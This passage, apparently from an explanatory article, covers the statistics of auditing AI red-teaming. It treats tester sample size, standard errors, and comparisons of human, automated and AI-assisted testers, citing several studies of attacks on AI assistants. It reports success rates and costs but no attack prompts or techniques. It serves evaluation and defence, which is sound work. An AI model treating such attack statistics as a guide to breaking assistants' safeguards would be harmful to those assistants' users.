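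Few studies publish enough data to draw such curves. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of text-based attacks on AI assistants, at least reports its human effort. Seven paid experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attempts, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. That is roughly 20 attempts an hour and $52 per success. The 13% success rate would be lower for any single model, because each attempt could succeed against any of several models.

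Untested goals can also distort a comparison. The researchers calculated results over 45 combinations of task and goal, but human testers had tried only 42 of them. The other three counted as zeros in the human results.

### Twelve testers are a small sample

Human testers vary widely in skill and effort. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, half the participants tried seven prompts or fewer, while one tried about 7,161, well over half of the total. A failure rate averaged over all the prompts would mostly have reflected that person's results, so the researchers included only a random sample of that person's prompts in their analysis.

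Giving each tester equal weight prevents one person from dominating the average, but the average still depends on who took part. Suppose 12 testers have an average success rate of 30%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error from the choice of testers alone is 15/√12, or about 4.3 points. More requests per person can't reduce this error, just as repeating the same 40 prompts can't reduce the error from having only 40 prompts.

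The table adds the chance variation within each person's results. It leaves out variation between prompts, which would increase the error further.

| Testers | Requests each | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 5.9 points |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 4.5 points |
| 12 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 4.3 points |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 2.5 points |

With 12 human testers, the 95% interval for the failure rate they find would run from about 20% to 40%, even if they made unlimited requests. If an automated tester's rate were known exactly, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points between the two rates. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the auditor would need about 20 human testers.

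An auditor can run an automated tester thousands of times, which can make the standard error misleadingly small. Those runs only show how well that one program does. Another program, or the same one with different settings, might do much better or worse. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave an automated tester different invented user profiles, and its success rate depended partly on the profile. To make a claim about automated testing in general, an auditor would need to use several programs, just as they would need several people to make a claim about human testers.

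### People working with automated tools

Many testers will use both methods. On Crucible, users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their pairs, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. People probably switched methods when the first one wasn't working, so the mixed pairs would include more of the difficult cases. The lower rate doesn't mean that human involvement made automation less effective.

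Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, avoided this problem by having each participant test both with and without AI help. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done such testing, to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and about half the students had the help first. The AI helpers suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports.

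The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. In total, 11 of 248 requests succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. The rate rose for 30 students and fell for six. The other 35 had no successes in either session, but this doesn't show that the help was useless to them, because students sent only about four requests per session. Even if all the students had been equally good, around 28 would have had no successes in either session by chance.

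When help was available, the suggested prompts succeeded 19.1% of the time. Prompts that students wrote themselves also did better, succeeding 12.9% of the time compared with 4.4% in the session without help. The students may have learned from the suggestions, or the students who ignored them may have tended to be those who already had good ideas.

The AI helpers had drawbacks for an audit. Six students said that the suggestions had shaped or narrowed the prompts they wrote afterwards, so a team that shares one helper may try a narrower range of prompts than you would expect from its size. Students also submitted 150 of the helpers' 160 draft reports unchanged. The failure detector flagged 275 of the 310 responses, far more than the 51 requests that the study counted as successes. Students still chose the same failure category as the detector for 96% of the flagged responses. An auditor should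 therefore have separate judges decide what counts as a failure, without seeing the helper's assessment.

Experienced testers may use such help differently. Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners work with AI-suggested prompts. The suggestions led the practitioners to try ideas they wouldn't have thought of themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. This finding is useful for designing a tool, but watching 11 people talk through their work can't provide a reliable failure rate.

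Park and colleagues' experiment had no condition in which the program worked alone, so it can't show what the students added to the program. An audit of a mixed team needs three groups with equal budgets: people alone, the program alone, and people with the program. The auditor should also record which goals each group reached, because groups with equal failure rates may have found different failures. Suppose people and a program each reach 16 of 40 goals. If they reach the same 16, using both adds nothing, but if only six overlap, they reach 26 together. A second group of people working separately would also reach some new goals, so the auditor should compare the 26 with the number that two human groups reach together.
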